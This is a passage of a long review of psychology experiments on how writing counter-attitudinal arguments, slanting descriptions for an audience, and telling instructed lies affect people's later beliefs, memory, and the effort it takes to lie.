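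Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues came closer to separating the effect of producing arguments from the effect of inferring one's views from one's own answers in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018). They asked people about political issues, then secretly changed some of the answers to the opposite position. Some participants only had to confirm the altered answers, while others also had to explain them. Many did not notice the switch and defended views they had never expressed. Self-perception predicts a shift in both groups, since both saw answers that appeared to be their own, and both did shift. But the change was considerably larger in those who had produced arguments, and it was still present a week later. A second experiment, with 232 people, gave the same results.

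Seeing an answer that appears to be one's own thus seems to have some effect, and explaining it adds a good deal more. But these participants thought they were defending their own opinions, whereas a student who opposes higher fees and writes in favour of them knows that she is not.

### Believing one's own case in order to persuade

In *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, von Hippel and Trivers (2011) argue that self-deception may have evolved because it helps people to deceive others. A liar may give himself away, and keeping the truth and the story apart takes extra mental effort. Someone who believes the story avoids both problems, and others may punish him less if they find out that it was false, because he can plead an honest mistake. If so, people who expect to have to persuade someone should begin to believe their case before they argue for it. Those who come to believe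 it are no longer lying, but they mislead their listeners just as much.

Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested this with 288 people in Munich, who took a 15-item intelligence test in groups of four. Half then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing "employers", face to face, that they had done well. The others heard nothing about this. Before any meetings, everyone privately estimated their chance of being in the top two of their group.

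The experimenters gave participants a financial reason to report their confidence honestly. Each participant named the probability of winning at which she would be indifferent between betting on her own result and entering a lottery for the same €3 prize. The computer then drew the lottery's odds at random. If they were better than the probability she had named, she entered the lottery. Otherwise, she bet on her own result. A participant who overstated her confidence could therefore end up betting on herself when the lottery gave her a better chance of winning. This makes it less likely that people were merely boasting.

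Two of every four people place in the top two, so unbiased answers would average about 50%. The control group averaged 57.8%, and the people who expected to persuade an employer averaged 62.0% (d = 0.23), so the prospect of persuading raised overconfidence from about 8 points to 12. The result was fragile. Its p-value was 0.049, and it lost statistical significance if one very pessimistic member of the control group was left out. But a follow-up with 400 new participants found a wider gap, 60.8% against 54.4% (d = 0.32). The researchers also looked for other motives, such as a wish to feel less guilty about lying or to appear consistent to the experimenter, and found no evidence of them.

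They then tested whether confidence persuades. Each contestant saw one ball drawn from an urn of 20. The urn held 15 black balls if the contestant was in the top two and 5 if not, so a black ball suggested a top-two place. By chance, some contestants got a misleading ball, which left them more or less confident than others who had done equally well. Each contestant then sat opposite the employers and said in one sentence how likely they were to be in the top two. Each extra percentage point of private confidence raised an employer's estimate by about 0.32 of a point, roughly half through the number the contestant gave and half through their manner.

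At that rate, the 4 extra points of confidence from the first stage would add little more than 1 point to an employer's estimate, so the benefit of self-deception in this experiment was small. Believing one's own story might help more against a listener who is good at spotting lies. Schwardmann and van der Weele trained some employers to spot lies, but a fault in the randomisation made these results hard to interpret.

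The contestants became more confident before they had said anything, so they could not have inferred their opinion from their own speech. But they could already have been rehearsing their case. A contestant who expects to defend her performance may recall the puzzles she found easy and skip the ones she guessed, which is a motivated form of biased search.

Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017) observed this kind of search directly in *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*. Scientific American's *Living a Lie* describes the experiment, in which 306 people online had to write a persuasive speech about a fictional man called Mark, with a bonus if it was effective. Some had to make him likeable, some had to make him unlikeable, and the rest could give their own impression. They first watched short videos of Mark and could stop whenever they liked. For some, he behaved well in the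 early videos and badly in the later ones, and for others the order was reversed.

People paid to praise Mark stopped watching sooner if the flattering videos came first. They then liked him more, and readers found their speeches more convincing. Those paid to criticise him showed the opposite pattern. The experimenters assigned the goal and the order of the videos, but not how much each writer came to like Mark, so the link between conviction and persuasiveness is only a correlation. The urn experiment is better evidence on that point. In *Strategically delusional*, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found the same sequence in people's beliefs about their own test performance. People who expected to persuade others overestimated how well they had done, sought information in a way that brought more flattering feedback, and became more persuasive as a result.

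In both studies, people deceived themselves through biased search, but researchers disagree about what biases it. The assignment may be enough, because it tells people which reasons to look for, or people may look harder for reassurance because they want to be convincing. Zhang and Rand (2024), in *Self-Persuasion When Incentivized to Persuade Other People*, designed an experiment to test these explanations. They would pay some people to write messages persuading others about a social issue, and pay other people to summarise the arguments on one side of it. If self-deception adds to the effect of the assignment, the persuaders should change their beliefs more than the summarisers. A later paper from Rand's group is titled *Self-persuasion does not imply self-deception* (2025).

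One assumption behind the theory, that liars often give themselves away, also looks doubtful. In *Why Don't People Lie More*, students recorded one true and one false account of a news event and tried to make viewers believe both. They expected viewers to believe 67% of their true accounts but only 51% of their false ones, and these expectations were miscalibrated. Schwardmann and van der Weele note that people in laboratories usually detect lies only slightly better than chance. If lies are seldom detected, people gain less from believing their own lies, at least when they lie to strangers.

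Self-deception explains the fee essays less well than biased search does. It correctly predicts no difference between free and instructed writers, since both addressed the same committee. But these students had no bonus for persuading the committee, and success might have raised their own fees, so on this theory they had good reason to stay unconvinced. Perhaps wanting to do an assigned job properly was motive enough. The laboratory studies also concern a stranger or one's own test score, about which people have no settled opinion to give up. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) found smaller shifts among competitive debaters than in the laboratory.

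### Arguing both sides in turn

Suppose a student who opposes higher fees writes an essay for them and then one against. According to the biased-search account, the second essay should undo much of the first one's effect, because she now has both sets of reasons in mind. She could still end up slightly more favourable to higher fees than she began, because some of the arguments for them may be new to her, while she has probably heard the arguments against them many times. The essay she wrote last should also influence her somewhat more, because its arguments are fresher in her mind.

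Self-perception theory predicts less attitude change when someone writes essays on both sides. She can infer from the essays that she writes what people ask for, but little about her own opinion. If she freely chose to write both, she might conclude that her views are fairly moderate.

If people believe things in order to persuade others, a speaker's opinion should move towards higher fees when she prepares to argue for them and back when she prepares the opposing speech. If she knows in advance that she will argue both sides, she should be more careful not to become attached to either. Experimenters could test this by telling only some participants about the second speech before they give the first, then measuring everyone's opinion after the first. Advance notice should reduce the first shift in opinion if self-deception causes it, but should matter much less if the arguments themselves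 cause it, provided that nobody starts collecting material for the other side early.

Two older experiments suggest that people can correct a one-sided search for reasons by searching again on the other side, though neither involved persuading an audience. Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff (1980) had people choose between two answers to general-knowledge questions and write down reasons before saying how sure they were. Writing a reason against their own answer made people's confidence more realistic, while writing a reason in favour made little difference, presumably because they had already thought of some. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston (1984) gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty research on whether it deters murder. Telling people to be fair did not help, but they judged the research more evenly when asked to consider what they would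 have made of the same study if it had found the opposite.

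## Adjusting a description to please an audience

People often slant what they say even when nobody has assigned them a side. Someone who knows that a friend likes a new colleague will usually describe the colleague more warmly to that friend than to someone who dislikes him. Psychologists call this *audience tuning*. Higgins, Rossignac-Milon and Echterhoff (2021) use the example to explain the *saying-is-believing effect*, in which the speaker later remembers the colleague's behaviour as better or worse than it was, to match her description. In most experiments where people slanted a message because someone paid them or told them to, their memories did not change in this way, so writing falsehoods on request may not carry the same risk.

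### Persistent or stubborn?

E. Tory Higgins and William Rholes devised the standard experiment in 1978. Students read a short essay about a man called Donald. They then described him, without giving his name, to a listener who knew him and would try to pick him out from several people. The experimenter mentioned in passing to some students that the listener liked Donald, and to others that the listener disliked him. After writing their descriptions, the students tried to recall the original essay.

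These essays describe behaviour that a reader could either admire or dislike. *The Influence of Communication Modality on the “Saying-Is-Believing” Effect* (2025), which reports a Chinese experiment, includes a passage about a person who could be called either persistent or stubborn, because he finishes whatever he has decided to do, however hard it is, and seldom changes his mind even when he probably should.

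A student describing the man in the passage to someone who likes him might call him determined and say he always sees things through. When she later tries to reproduce the passage, she might write that he never gives up, but leave out that he sometimes should. A student writing to someone who dislikes him might call him pig-headed, and later recall only that he won't change his mind when he is wrong. Both recollections are based on the passage but are incomplete.

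In later versions of the experiment, two raters score the tone of each message and each recollection from −5 (extremely negative) to +5 (extremely positive), without knowing the listener's opinion. All participants have read the same essay, so if the listener's opinion had no effect on memory, the recollections should average about the same score in both groups.

Higgins and Rholes found that the students wrote messages that matched the listener's opinion and that their recollections of the essay leaned the same way, even when they first tried to recall it two weeks later. Other students learned the listener's opinion and expected to write a message but never did. Their recollections showed no bias, so knowing the listener's opinion was not enough to cause it.

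Higgins and Rholes suggested that writers have two memories, one of the essay and one of their own message, and that the memory of the essay fades faster. If so, the reason for slanting the message should make no difference. A student paid to call Donald pig-headed would later draw on the same message as one who did it to suit the listener.

### Whether the listener understood, and who the listener was

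*Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory* (Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll, 2005) reports three experiments at the University of Cologne that tested this explanation. In the first, 65 students read an essay about "Michael" and described him to another volunteer, "Armin". Ten minutes later, the experimenter told some of them that Armin had recognised Michael from their description and told the others that he had not. Everyone then tried to reproduce the essay, word for word if possible.

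In the second experiment, 66 students wrote either to a fellow student or to a trainee hairdresser. The researchers chose the hairdresser as a member of an "out-group", a group that the writers did not belong to and felt little similarity to. The experimenter did not say whether Armin had recognised Michael, but 64 of the 66 students assumed that he had. The third experiment, with 127 students, varied both the listener and the feedback.

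The table gives the average tone of what the students recalled. A larger gap means that their memories leaned further towards the listener's opinion.

| Experiment | Listener | Feedback | Listener liked Michael | Listener disliked Michael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Volunteer | Recognised him | 0.84 | −0.63 | 1.47 |
| 1 | Volunteer | Did not | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| 2 | Student | None | 0.91 | −0.82 | 1.73 |
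| 2 | Hairdresser | None | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| 3 | Student | Recognised him | 1.22 | −0.72 | 1.94 |
| 3 | Student | Did not | −0.13 | −0.24 | 0.11 |
| 3 | Hairdresser | Recognised him | 0.28 | −0.57 | 0.85 |
| 3 | Hairdresser | Did not | −0.13 | −0.16 | 0.03 |

The bias almost disappeared when students heard that Armin had not recognised Michael. They had already written their messages, and had slanted them about as much as the other students had, so nothing that happened during the writing can explain the difference. The result appeared in both experiments that used such feedback, and the difference between the two kinds of feedback was statistically significant each time.

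The evidence about the hairdresser is weaker. In the second experiment, the bias was significantly smaller with the hairdresser than with the student, but it may not have been zero, since a comparison of 33 people has roughly a seven in ten chance of missing a medium-sized effect. In the third experiment, the listener's group made no statistically reliable difference to the bias, and students who heard that the hairdresser had recognised Michael showed some sign of bias (d = 0.62, p = 0.07). However, *Adjusting shared reality*, by Echterhoff, Kopietz and Higgins, found no bias with an out-group listener when the experimenter passed on the news of success.

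### Shared reality

Echterhoff and Higgins explain these results with the idea of *shared reality*, the experience of having the same belief, feeling or judgement as someone else about a particular thing. People seek it partly to understand the world and partly to feel close to others. The essay leaves the student unsure what Michael is like, but Armin knows him. If Armin likes him, "independent" is probably a better description than "aloof". She writes it down, assumes that Armin agrees, and from then on treats it as a fact about Michael.

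Armin's opinion is some evidence about Michael, so the student can reasonably let it influence her picture of him. Her mistake is to let it affect her report of what the essay contained. If Armin then fails to recognise Michael, she has less reason to rely on his opinion or on a message written to fit it. In the third experiment, students trusted Armin's judgement of people less after he failed, by about one point on a seven-point scale. Students who had written warmer messages also recalled a warmer essay if they were among those who trusted him most (a correlation of 0.44), but not if they were among those who trusted him least (0.01).

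Trust can produce the bias even when people write no message. In *Effects of communication on social knowledge*, Higgins, Echterhoff and colleagues (2007) compared single listeners with groups. Students' memories leaned towards a single listener's opinion only if they had written to him, as in 1978. When three listeners shared an opinion, students' memories leaned towards it even if they had written nothing. The bias in students who wrote nothing therefore came from relying on other people's opinions rather than from practice.

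Pinelli and colleagues (2022), citing the Cologne experiments, note that a slanted message is not enough by itself, because the writer also has to believe that it brought her and the listener to the same view.

### Slanting a message for another reason

In 2008 Echterhoff, Higgins and two colleagues published four experiments on people who had some other reason to slant their message. *Shared Reality* (Echterhoff, Higgins and Levine, 2009) reports that in each experiment, one group did the standard task and their memories leaned towards the listener's opinion as usual.

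In one experiment, the comparison group could earn money by writing a message that matched the listener's opinion. In another, it had to amuse the listener with an exaggerated, almost caricatured description. Both groups slanted their messages more than people doing the standard task, but their memories showed no corresponding bias. The people who wrote the exaggerated descriptions also did not consider them valid descriptions of the man.

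In a third experiment, on politeness, German students wrote to either a German or a Turkish listener. They adjusted their messages equally to both, but those writing to the Turkish listener more often said they had made an active effort to do so. Only those writing to the German listener showed the memory bias. Politeness may not explain this difference, because the students also trusted the Turkish listener's judgement less. *Shared Reality in Intergroup Communication*, by Echterhoff, Kopietz and Higgins, reports that the bias returned when German students wrote to three Turkish listeners who all had the same opinion of the person described.

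The last experiment in the 2008 paper came closest to asking people to say something false. The experimenter told some students to describe the man positively or negatively, whichever suited the listener. They did so, but their memories of him did not shift to match their descriptions.

*Shared-Reality Effects on Memory* (Kopietz, Hellmann and colleagues, 2010) repeated that experiment with 156 students in Bielefeld and gave fuller figures. Students who received the instruction slanted their messages more than those who did not. Recollections leaned towards the listener's opinion among students without the instruction (d = 0.95) and away from it among those with it (d = 0.32, not statistically significant). About 40 instructed students wrote to each kind of listener, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 0.8 against the listener's opinion to 0.1 towards it. It is therefore very unlikely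 that their recollections were biased towards the listener's opinion by close to the usual amount.

Kopietz and his co-authors checked whether the instructed students had noticed the slant in their messages and overcorrected for it when recalling the essay. The students who had slanted most did not lean furthest the other way. Among instructed students writing to the same kind of listener, those who wrote more warmly about Michael recalled a somewhat warmer essay. Some of them may have liked Michael more from the start, which would have affected both their messages and their recall.

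The results were also not detectably different when students learned the listener's opinion, and received any instruction, after reading the essay rather than before. The usual bias does not depend on reading the essay with a listener in mind. This makes the experiment more relevant to ordinary life, where someone asked to write a reference or a review has generally already met the employee or used the product.

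In the 2008 experiments, when people had another reason for slanting their message, such as money, their memory of the essay did not lean towards the listener's opinion. However, they reproduced, if anything, fewer of its points correctly, and they were no better at telling whether a statement such as "The person tries to save money" came from the essay or from their own message.

An earlier result conflicts with this. Echterhoff and colleagues report that Alexander Todorov (2002) conspicuously instructed some participants to match the listener's opinion. Their overall impression of the person they had described no longer leaned towards that opinion, but their memory of his behaviour still did. Two later experiments found that an instruction removed the memory bias as well, so the evidence, though mixed, favours that conclusion.

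### Dissonance again?

Dissonance theory seems to explain the absence of a bias just as well. The Stanford students who lied for $20 had a good excuse and kept their opinion of the peg task, and a student who slants a description for money or on instruction also has an excuse. Echterhoff and colleagues give several reasons for rejecting this explanation. For example, they argue that a failed message should make its writer more uncomfortable and so increase the bias, but the bias disappeared when the message failed.

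That argument is not convincing, because a writer whose message fails has misled nobody and may have less to feel bad about. In 1970, Joel Cooper and Stephen Worchel repeated a version of the Stanford experiment and found that students changed their opinion of the dull task only when the listener seemed to believe them.

Their other arguments are better. In three experiments, the outside pressure people felt to slant their message had practically no relation to how biased their memory was. If having an excuse protected memory, those who felt the most pressure should have shown the least bias. People who trusted the listener also showed more bias, whereas dissonance theory implies that they should show less, because they have less reason to feel that they misled anyone. Both findings depend on people's ratings of their own motives or trust, so the case for shared reality is good but not conclusive.

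The results also seem to conflict with the fee essays in the 39 laboratories, where students told to write changed their opinions as much as those who were free to refuse. Requested arguments may change a person's opinion even when requested descriptions don't affect memory, because arguing can give the writer a new reason. A student who thinks of bursaries as an argument for higher fees has a reason that is just as good when she remembers being told to look for one, whereas a student who calls Michael aloof because the experimenter wanted a negative description has learned nothing new about him and can drop the word after the task.

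### Requested and unrequested slant

Suppose a shop pays someone to write a glowing review of a kettle she has used for a month. She knows that she wrote "quick and quiet" for the money, and these experiments suggest that the phrase will have little effect on how she remembers the kettle.

Memory seems to be at greater risk when people slant a description without being asked to. If the reviewer praises the kettle to a friend who loves hers, she can't attribute her praise to payment, and she may take her friend's opinion as a sign that the kettle really is good. Her praise may be milder than the paid review and still have more effect on what she remembers.

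Trying to please someone important may not have this effect. In another experiment that Echterhoff and colleagues describe, students wrote about an employee to either a student temp or a company board member. They adjusted their messages to suit both, but their memories leaned only towards the temp's opinion. The board member knew more about assessing staff, but the students trusted the temp more and were more willing to be close to him or her. An employee who tells people what they want to hear may therefore be less likely to end up remembering things a director's way than a friendly co-worker's.

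### How strong is the evidence?

Several researchers outside the original team have reproduced the basic effect, including Constantine Sedikides in 1990 and Todorov in 2002. Liang, Lin and Souma studied large audiences in Japan in *How Group Perception Affects What People Share and How People Feel* (2021). People adjusted their messages when they saw the audience as a single unit and trusted its judgement, and the changes then influenced their own impression of the person they had described.

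By contrast, the results on payment, entertainment and politeness come mainly from Echterhoff, Higgins and their co-authors. Their samples were small, partly because they expected large effects. In 2005 they assumed a bias of about d = 1.2 when choosing their sample sizes. Samples chosen this way are large enough to detect a bias of that size but too small to show that there is none.

The same researchers ran the pooled analyses, using their own experiments. In one, across the 2008 studies, trust in the listener's view predicted the memory bias, but accurate recall of the essay and the ability to tell the essay from the message did not. Another, in Echterhoff and colleagues' work on out-groups, suggested that the bias grows when listeners are more expert, when they agree with one another and when the speaker has actually written to them. There does not seem to be a pooled estimate for the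 whole field, or a replication on the scale of the fee essays.

The Chinese experiment of 2025 compared writing online with talking face to face. The researchers recruited 80 students in Tianjin and excluded ten who were suspicious. Each of the remaining 70 described one person by typing to a listener and another by speaking to the listener in the same room. The listener was a confederate who could nod or frown but not speak. After each description, the student heard that the listener had recognised the person.

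Messages and memories both leaned strongly towards the listener's opinion. When the listener disliked the person, recollections were further from neutral after typing (2.10 points) than after talking (0.78). When the listener liked the person, recollections were further from neutral after talking (3.17 against 1.76). The researchers suggest that people express negative views more freely when nobody can see them. But visibility was not the only difference, because face-to-face speakers also saw the listener's reactions and expected that they and the listener would rate each other afterwards. Scores on questionnaires about shared reality did not explain why the results differed between typing and talking.

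The figures warrant some caution because the published test statistic implies a memory effect of about d = 5.5, more than four times what the Cologne experiments found. Two groups that far apart would hardly overlap. After talking to a listener who liked the person, students also recalled the person in more extreme terms than they had used in their descriptions. Each student did the task twice and could expect the second memory test, which may have contributed to these results. The experiment adds to the evidence that the basic effect occurs in China. However, it does not test slanting on request, because every student heard that the listener had understood and nobody slanted a message for pay or on instruction.

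### From slant to falsehood

Calling a persistent man stubborn is unfair, but it is not clearly false. The essays are ambiguous by design. According to the shared-reality account they have to be, because people rely on a listener's opinion when they are unsure of their own. In a second experiment with 74 students, Kopietz and colleagues told some that they were poor judges of other people and the rest that they were good ones. Only those told they were poor judges adjusted their messages to the listener. Someone who tells an outright lie normally has no doubt about the truth, so under this account their memory should drift less. Psychologists have tested memory for lies with other methods.

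Participants in most of these experiments also had no opinion of Donald or Michael beforehand, whereas someone who argues against her own view already has an opinion. Wagner and Echterhoff (2025), in *Audience tuning effects on communicators’ memory*, have begun to study the role of the speaker's own first judgement.

None of the experiments measured willingness to lie. A student who now remembers Michael as aloof, and says so to someone else, is mistaken but sincere. The students who slanted their messages for money are a more interesting case, because they trusted what they had written less than other students did and sent it anyway. The experience may not have changed their honesty, or it may have taught them that misdescribing a stranger is an easy way to earn a few euros. To find out, the researchers would have had to give them another chance to gain by misleading someone, this time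 without offering to reward them for it.

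## Lying on instruction: memory for the truth and the effort of lying

Some researchers have told people to claim falsely that they had a childhood accident, that they never saw a certain picture, or that they have forgotten a murder. These experiments are the closest human parallel to asking a language model to say something false. Most test either what people remember afterwards or how much effort lying takes.

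The listeners in these experiments often know that some of the answers will be false. *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects* (Otgaar, Mangiulli and colleagues, 2023) quotes a definition that requires a lie to be told without forewarning, so some of these statements would not count as lies. But the speakers usually try to hide which answers are false, so their statements fall somewhere between the Stanford student's lie and an actor's line.

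### Inventing, denying and pretending to forget

Otgaar and Baker (2018), in *When lying changes memory for the truth*, argue that the effect of a lie on the liar's memory depends on the kind of lie. For example, a man who saw his brother break a shop window could tell the police that a stranger in a green coat threw a stone, insist that nobody broke anything, or say that he can't remember the afternoon.

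To invent the stranger, he has to picture a scene, and he may later mistake it for something he saw. Psychologists explain such mistakes as errors in *source monitoring*, the process of judging where a memory came from. Vivid sights and sounds in a memory suggest that the event was real, while remembering how you worked it out suggests that you imagined it. If he can still picture the green coat but has forgotten making it up, he may conclude that he saw it.

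If he flatly denies it, he doesn't have to imagine any false details. He is more likely to forget something, such as ever having discussed the window with the police. Pretending to have forgotten also tends to leave gaps in his memory, because he doesn't rehearse what happened as he would by describing it honestly. Otgaar and colleagues note that some people who feign amnesia also invent details, and that they make more false additions when they later try to tell the truth.

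People can come to remember things they made up even if they never meant to deceive anyone. In an experiment that Otgaar and colleagues describe, Quin Chrobak and Maria Zaragoza showed people a film and then made them answer questions about events that were not in it, guessing if necessary. After one week, few participants claimed to have seen the events they had made up, but after eight weeks participants did so nearly half the time.

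### Childhood events that never happened

Danielle Polage, a psychologist at Central Washington University, has studied whether people come to believe stories they invent about their own childhood. In her experiments, people rate how likely it is that various events happened to them before age ten. They then try to convince an interviewer that some of the unlikely events did happen, and later give honest ratings of all the events again.

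In the two studies in *Fabrication deflation?* (Polage, 2004), most participants rated an event as less likely to have happened after lying that it had. Making up a story may have reminded them that they had no real memory of the event. But 10–16% reported the maximum belief that it had happened. Polage points out that telling the story may have brought back a real memory, so these participants did not necessarily come to believe something false. Someone who doubts that she ever got lost in a shop may have forgotten that she did.

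Two later experiments found the reverse on average. Polage (2012), in *Fabrication inflation increases as source monitoring ability decreases*, reported that belief in an event rose more often when people had lied about it than when they had not. The rise was related to how often people said they lied, how uncomfortable they felt while lying, and how prone they were to dissociation, which includes lapses such as driving somewhere and not remembering part of the trip.

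*The Effect of Telling Lies on Belief in the Truth* (Polage, 2017) gives the fullest figures and separates telling a lie from only preparing one. Polage chose four events for each of 45 students, preferably events the student had rated 2 on a scale from 1 (definitely did not happen) to 8 (definitely did). Each student wrote a detailed account of one event and then told it to the interviewer, told a second without preparation, wrote about a third without telling it, and did nothing with the fourth. Written and spoken accounts had to include where the student had been, who was with them and how they had felt. Two weeks later, the average ratings had changed as follows.

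| | Told to the interviewer | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared in writing | +1.51 | +0.80 |
| Not prepared | +1.02 | +0.44 |

Belief in the events that students had lied about aloud rose by an average of 1.27 points, compared with 0.62 for the other two (p = 0.03, d ≈ 0.3). Telling the lie therefore accounts for about two-thirds of a point. Preparation made no statistically significant difference. Even the event that students had done nothing with rose by 0.44, probably because the study used events with low ratings, some of which were low by chance. A lied-about event that started at 2 would have ended at about 3.3, so the typical student still thought it had probably not happened.

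The average can also rise even if most people believe their lies less, because a rating of 2 can fall by only one point but can rise by six. If seven people in ten lower their rating from 2 to 1 and the other three raise theirs from 2 to 6, the average rises by half a point.

It is unclear why telling the lie mattered more than writing it. Students may have wanted to believe a story they had presented as true, as dissonance theory would predict, but saying something aloud also makes it easier to remember. Polage adds that some students may have kept up the lie when they gave their final ratings. This study also did not replicate the link with dissociation, so it is still unclear who is most at risk.

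People sometimes seem to believe an entirely invented life story. In-Mind's *Can We Believe in Our Own Lies?* describes Binjamin Wilkomirski, who published a memoir in 1995 about surviving the Holocaust as a child. The memoir was false, but he apparently went on believing it. One case cannot show whether he came to believe the story by telling it or told it because he already believed it. In *Adopting a fictitious autobiography*, Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues (2020) tested whether telling such a story changes belief by having people take on a false biography for an extended period and defend it in an interview. Their belief in the false events did not change, even a year later. If repeated lying steadily weakened memory for the truth, this experiment should have shown it more clearly than a single interview would.

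### Denials and feigned amnesia

Denying something takes less time than inventing a description, and people forget their denials more easily. Vieira and Lane (2013), in *How you lie affects what you remember*, showed people (24, according to PsyBlog's *Lying*) pictures of objects, then had them lie or tell the truth about those objects and some new ones. The lies were either false descriptions of objects they had never seen or false denials of having seen objects that were in the pictures. Two days later, participants remembered their false descriptions well but their false denials relatively poorly.

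Honest denials could also distort memory. When people had truthfully and repeatedly denied seeing an object, it could later seem familiar, and some mistook that familiarity for a sign that they had seen it. In a university press release reprinted by Science 2.0, Lane explains that people forget the denials that made the object familiar. An innocent suspect who keeps denying that he was in a certain bar might therefore begin to feel that he knows the place.

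Other researchers have found that people who falsely deny details of a video often forget, a week later, that they discussed those details with the interviewer, though they usually still remember the details themselves. Nair and Reddy (2026), in *Tracing memory suppression and transformation*, describe some exceptions, including an experiment in which people experienced a virtual plane crash and then denied seeing parts of it. They later remembered less of both the interview and the crash. Denying an event may also make people less sure that it happened. Polage reported this effect in *Liar, Liar, Memory on Fire* (2013) for events people had thought likely, but Otgaar and colleagues describe an experiment in which denial did not weaken belief.

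Memory for one's own actions seems harder to erase. Bücken, Otgaar and colleagues (2022), in *Can false denials turn fact into fiction?*, had 30 people perform some simple actions, such as crossing their arms, and only imagine others. Each participant then repeatedly denied performing one of the real actions and repeatedly claimed to have performed one of the imagined ones. Afterwards, 16 of the 30 classified the action they had falsely claimed as performed, but none classified the one they had denied as imagined. So a guilty suspect is unlikely to forget a crime just by denying it, while an innocent one who keeps confessing may be at more risk of falsely remembering it, especially if he has pictured himself committing it.

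Pretending to have forgotten a crime seems to weaken memory of it somewhat. Mangiulli, van Oorsouw and colleagues (2018), in *Feigning Amnesia Moderately Impairs Memory for a Mock Crime Video*, showed 111 people a film of a man strangling another with a belt and asked them to imagine that they were the killer. A third of them then confessed in detail, a third feigned amnesia, and the rest gave no account. A week later, everyone tried to recall the film honestly. The confessors recalled 17% of its details, the feigners 13%, and those who gave no account 7%.

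The feigners did worse than the confessors (d = 0.61), but better than people who had given no earlier account. Giving any account of an event seems to help preserve the memory, and an honest account seems to help most. If pretending to forget had erased the crime from memory, the feigners should have done worse than both other groups. When asked specific questions about the film, they did about as well as the confessors, and they did not invent significantly more details.

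Otgaar and colleagues cite several recent experiments in which participants could choose whether to lie. The effects on memory were similar to those of instructed lies, although one might expect chosen lies to affect memory more, since people following an instruction know that the story isn't theirs. By contrast, in the work on audience tuning, an instruction to slant a description prevented the usual bias. Perhaps an invented event gives people a whole scene to confuse with reality, while a slanted description mostly changes a few words.

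### How much longer a lie takes

People usually take slightly longer to lie on instruction than to tell the truth, and they make more mistakes when lying. Most researchers think the true answer comes to mind first and people have to hold it back. The *Sheffield lie test* measures this delay. Participants press a key to answer yes or no to questions about what they have done that day, such as "Did you drink water?" They answer truthfully or falsely depending on the colour of the answer labels, and a computer records how long they take.

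cost of lying = average time for false answers − average time for true answers

Participants could make the test easier by mentally swapping the meanings of the keys whenever the colour meant they should lie. To prevent this, researchers mix in trials in which the word "yes" or "no" appears and participants must always press the matching key.

Bruno Verschuere and colleagues used the test in 2011 to see whether frequent lying makes lying easier. One group lied on 75% of the questions, another on 50% and a third on 25%. The more often people lied, the less lying slowed them down and the fewer extra errors it caused. But the experimenters measured these effects only while the groups were lying at different rates, so the difference might have vanished as soon as everyone lied on half the questions.

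Van Bockstaele, Verschuere and colleagues (2012), in *Learning to Lie*, tested this with 42 students in three groups of 14. All of them began and ended with equal numbers of lies and true answers. In the training phase between, one half of the questions was treated differently in each group: the first group always lied on them, the second always answered truthfully, and the third did each equally often. On the other half, everyone lied half the time. The table shows how many milliseconds longer, on average, it took to lie than to answer truthfully.

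| Lies during training | Training questions, before | Training questions, after | Other questions, before | Other questions, during | Other questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 111 | 24 | 222 | 53 | 180 |
| 50% | 226 | 131 | 148 | 145 | 171 |
| 25% | 189 | 269 | 163 | 239 | 127 |

On the other questions, lying became much easier for the group that lied most, but the advantage disappeared once the training ended. Van Bockstaele and colleagues suggest several reasons why it was temporary. For example, people are slower when they switch tasks, and someone who lies on most trials seldom has to switch from telling the truth to lying.

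On the training questions, the groups still differed afterwards, and Van Bockstaele and colleagues conclude that practice makes a specific lie easier. Their data on speed support this only weakly. The extra time needed to lie fell by 87 milliseconds in the group that had practised lying, but by 95 in the group that had lied and told the truth equally often. The most notable change was a rise of 80 milliseconds among people who had practised the true answers. The error rates fit the conclusion better, since they fell most in the group that had practised lying. However, the final test took place in the same session, so it doesn't show how easy the lies would have been a week later.

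*A Repeated Lie Becomes a Truth?* (Hu, Chen and Fu, 2012) reports a clearer reduction in an experiment with 48 people in China. Participants saw names, dates and towns and pressed one key for their own details and another for someone else's. In the lying round they had to do the reverse, as if hiding their identity. Sixteen people then did an unrelated task, 16 were told that slow answers had given them away and that they should speed up, and 16 were told the same and also did 360 practice trials.

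The unrelated task made no difference to how much longer it took people to lie than to tell the truth. Advice alone cut this difference from 112 to 63 milliseconds, and advice with practice cut it from 109 to 16. About half of the improvement in the practice group might therefore have come from trying harder. The 16 milliseconds were not statistically distinguishable from zero, but with so few people the true figure could be as high as about 39. Hu and colleagues also tested people on the same few details they had practised with, so the study did not show that anyone had become faster at telling new lies.

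Researchers disagree about whether lying takes less effort with practice. An earlier study led by Ray Johnson found that it did not, but the participants alternated between rounds of lying and rounds of telling the truth, which may have undone any training. *Assessing the impact of previous experience on lie effects through a transfer paradigm* describes the debate as unresolved and notes that no study has found lying to be faster than telling the truth.

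If practice does help, it seems to help mainly with the lie a person has rehearsed. The receptionist who falsely tells callers that the manager is out would gain little from that practice when a caller asks an unexpected question. Skilled liars may also avoid some of the effort by reusing true stories. Polage cites evidence that liars often do this, for instance by moving a real evening in a restaurant to the night they are asked about, which leaves them with less to invent.

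### Does an easier lie become more tempting?

In these tests, participants lie or tell the truth according to the colour of the labels. *Psychopathic Traits and Their Relationship with the Cognitive Costs and Compulsive Nature of Lying in Offenders* found that lying took offenders the usual extra effort. It also discusses a theory that divides lying into parts: the truth comes to mind, then the person decides to lie, makes up the lie and tries to appear sincere. Instructions remove the decision, which is the part that matters most for honesty. A participant who presses "no" because the labels are yellow hasn't weighed the truth against anything he might gain, and he deceives nobody.

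Greater ease could still affect the decision to lie. Someone who avoids lying because she expects to stumble over her words might be more tempted once she has a fluent story ready, though someone who avoids it because she thinks it is wrong would still have the same reason. The training experiments cannot show which motive is more common, because the researchers recorded only speed and errors and never gave people a chance to lie for their own gain.

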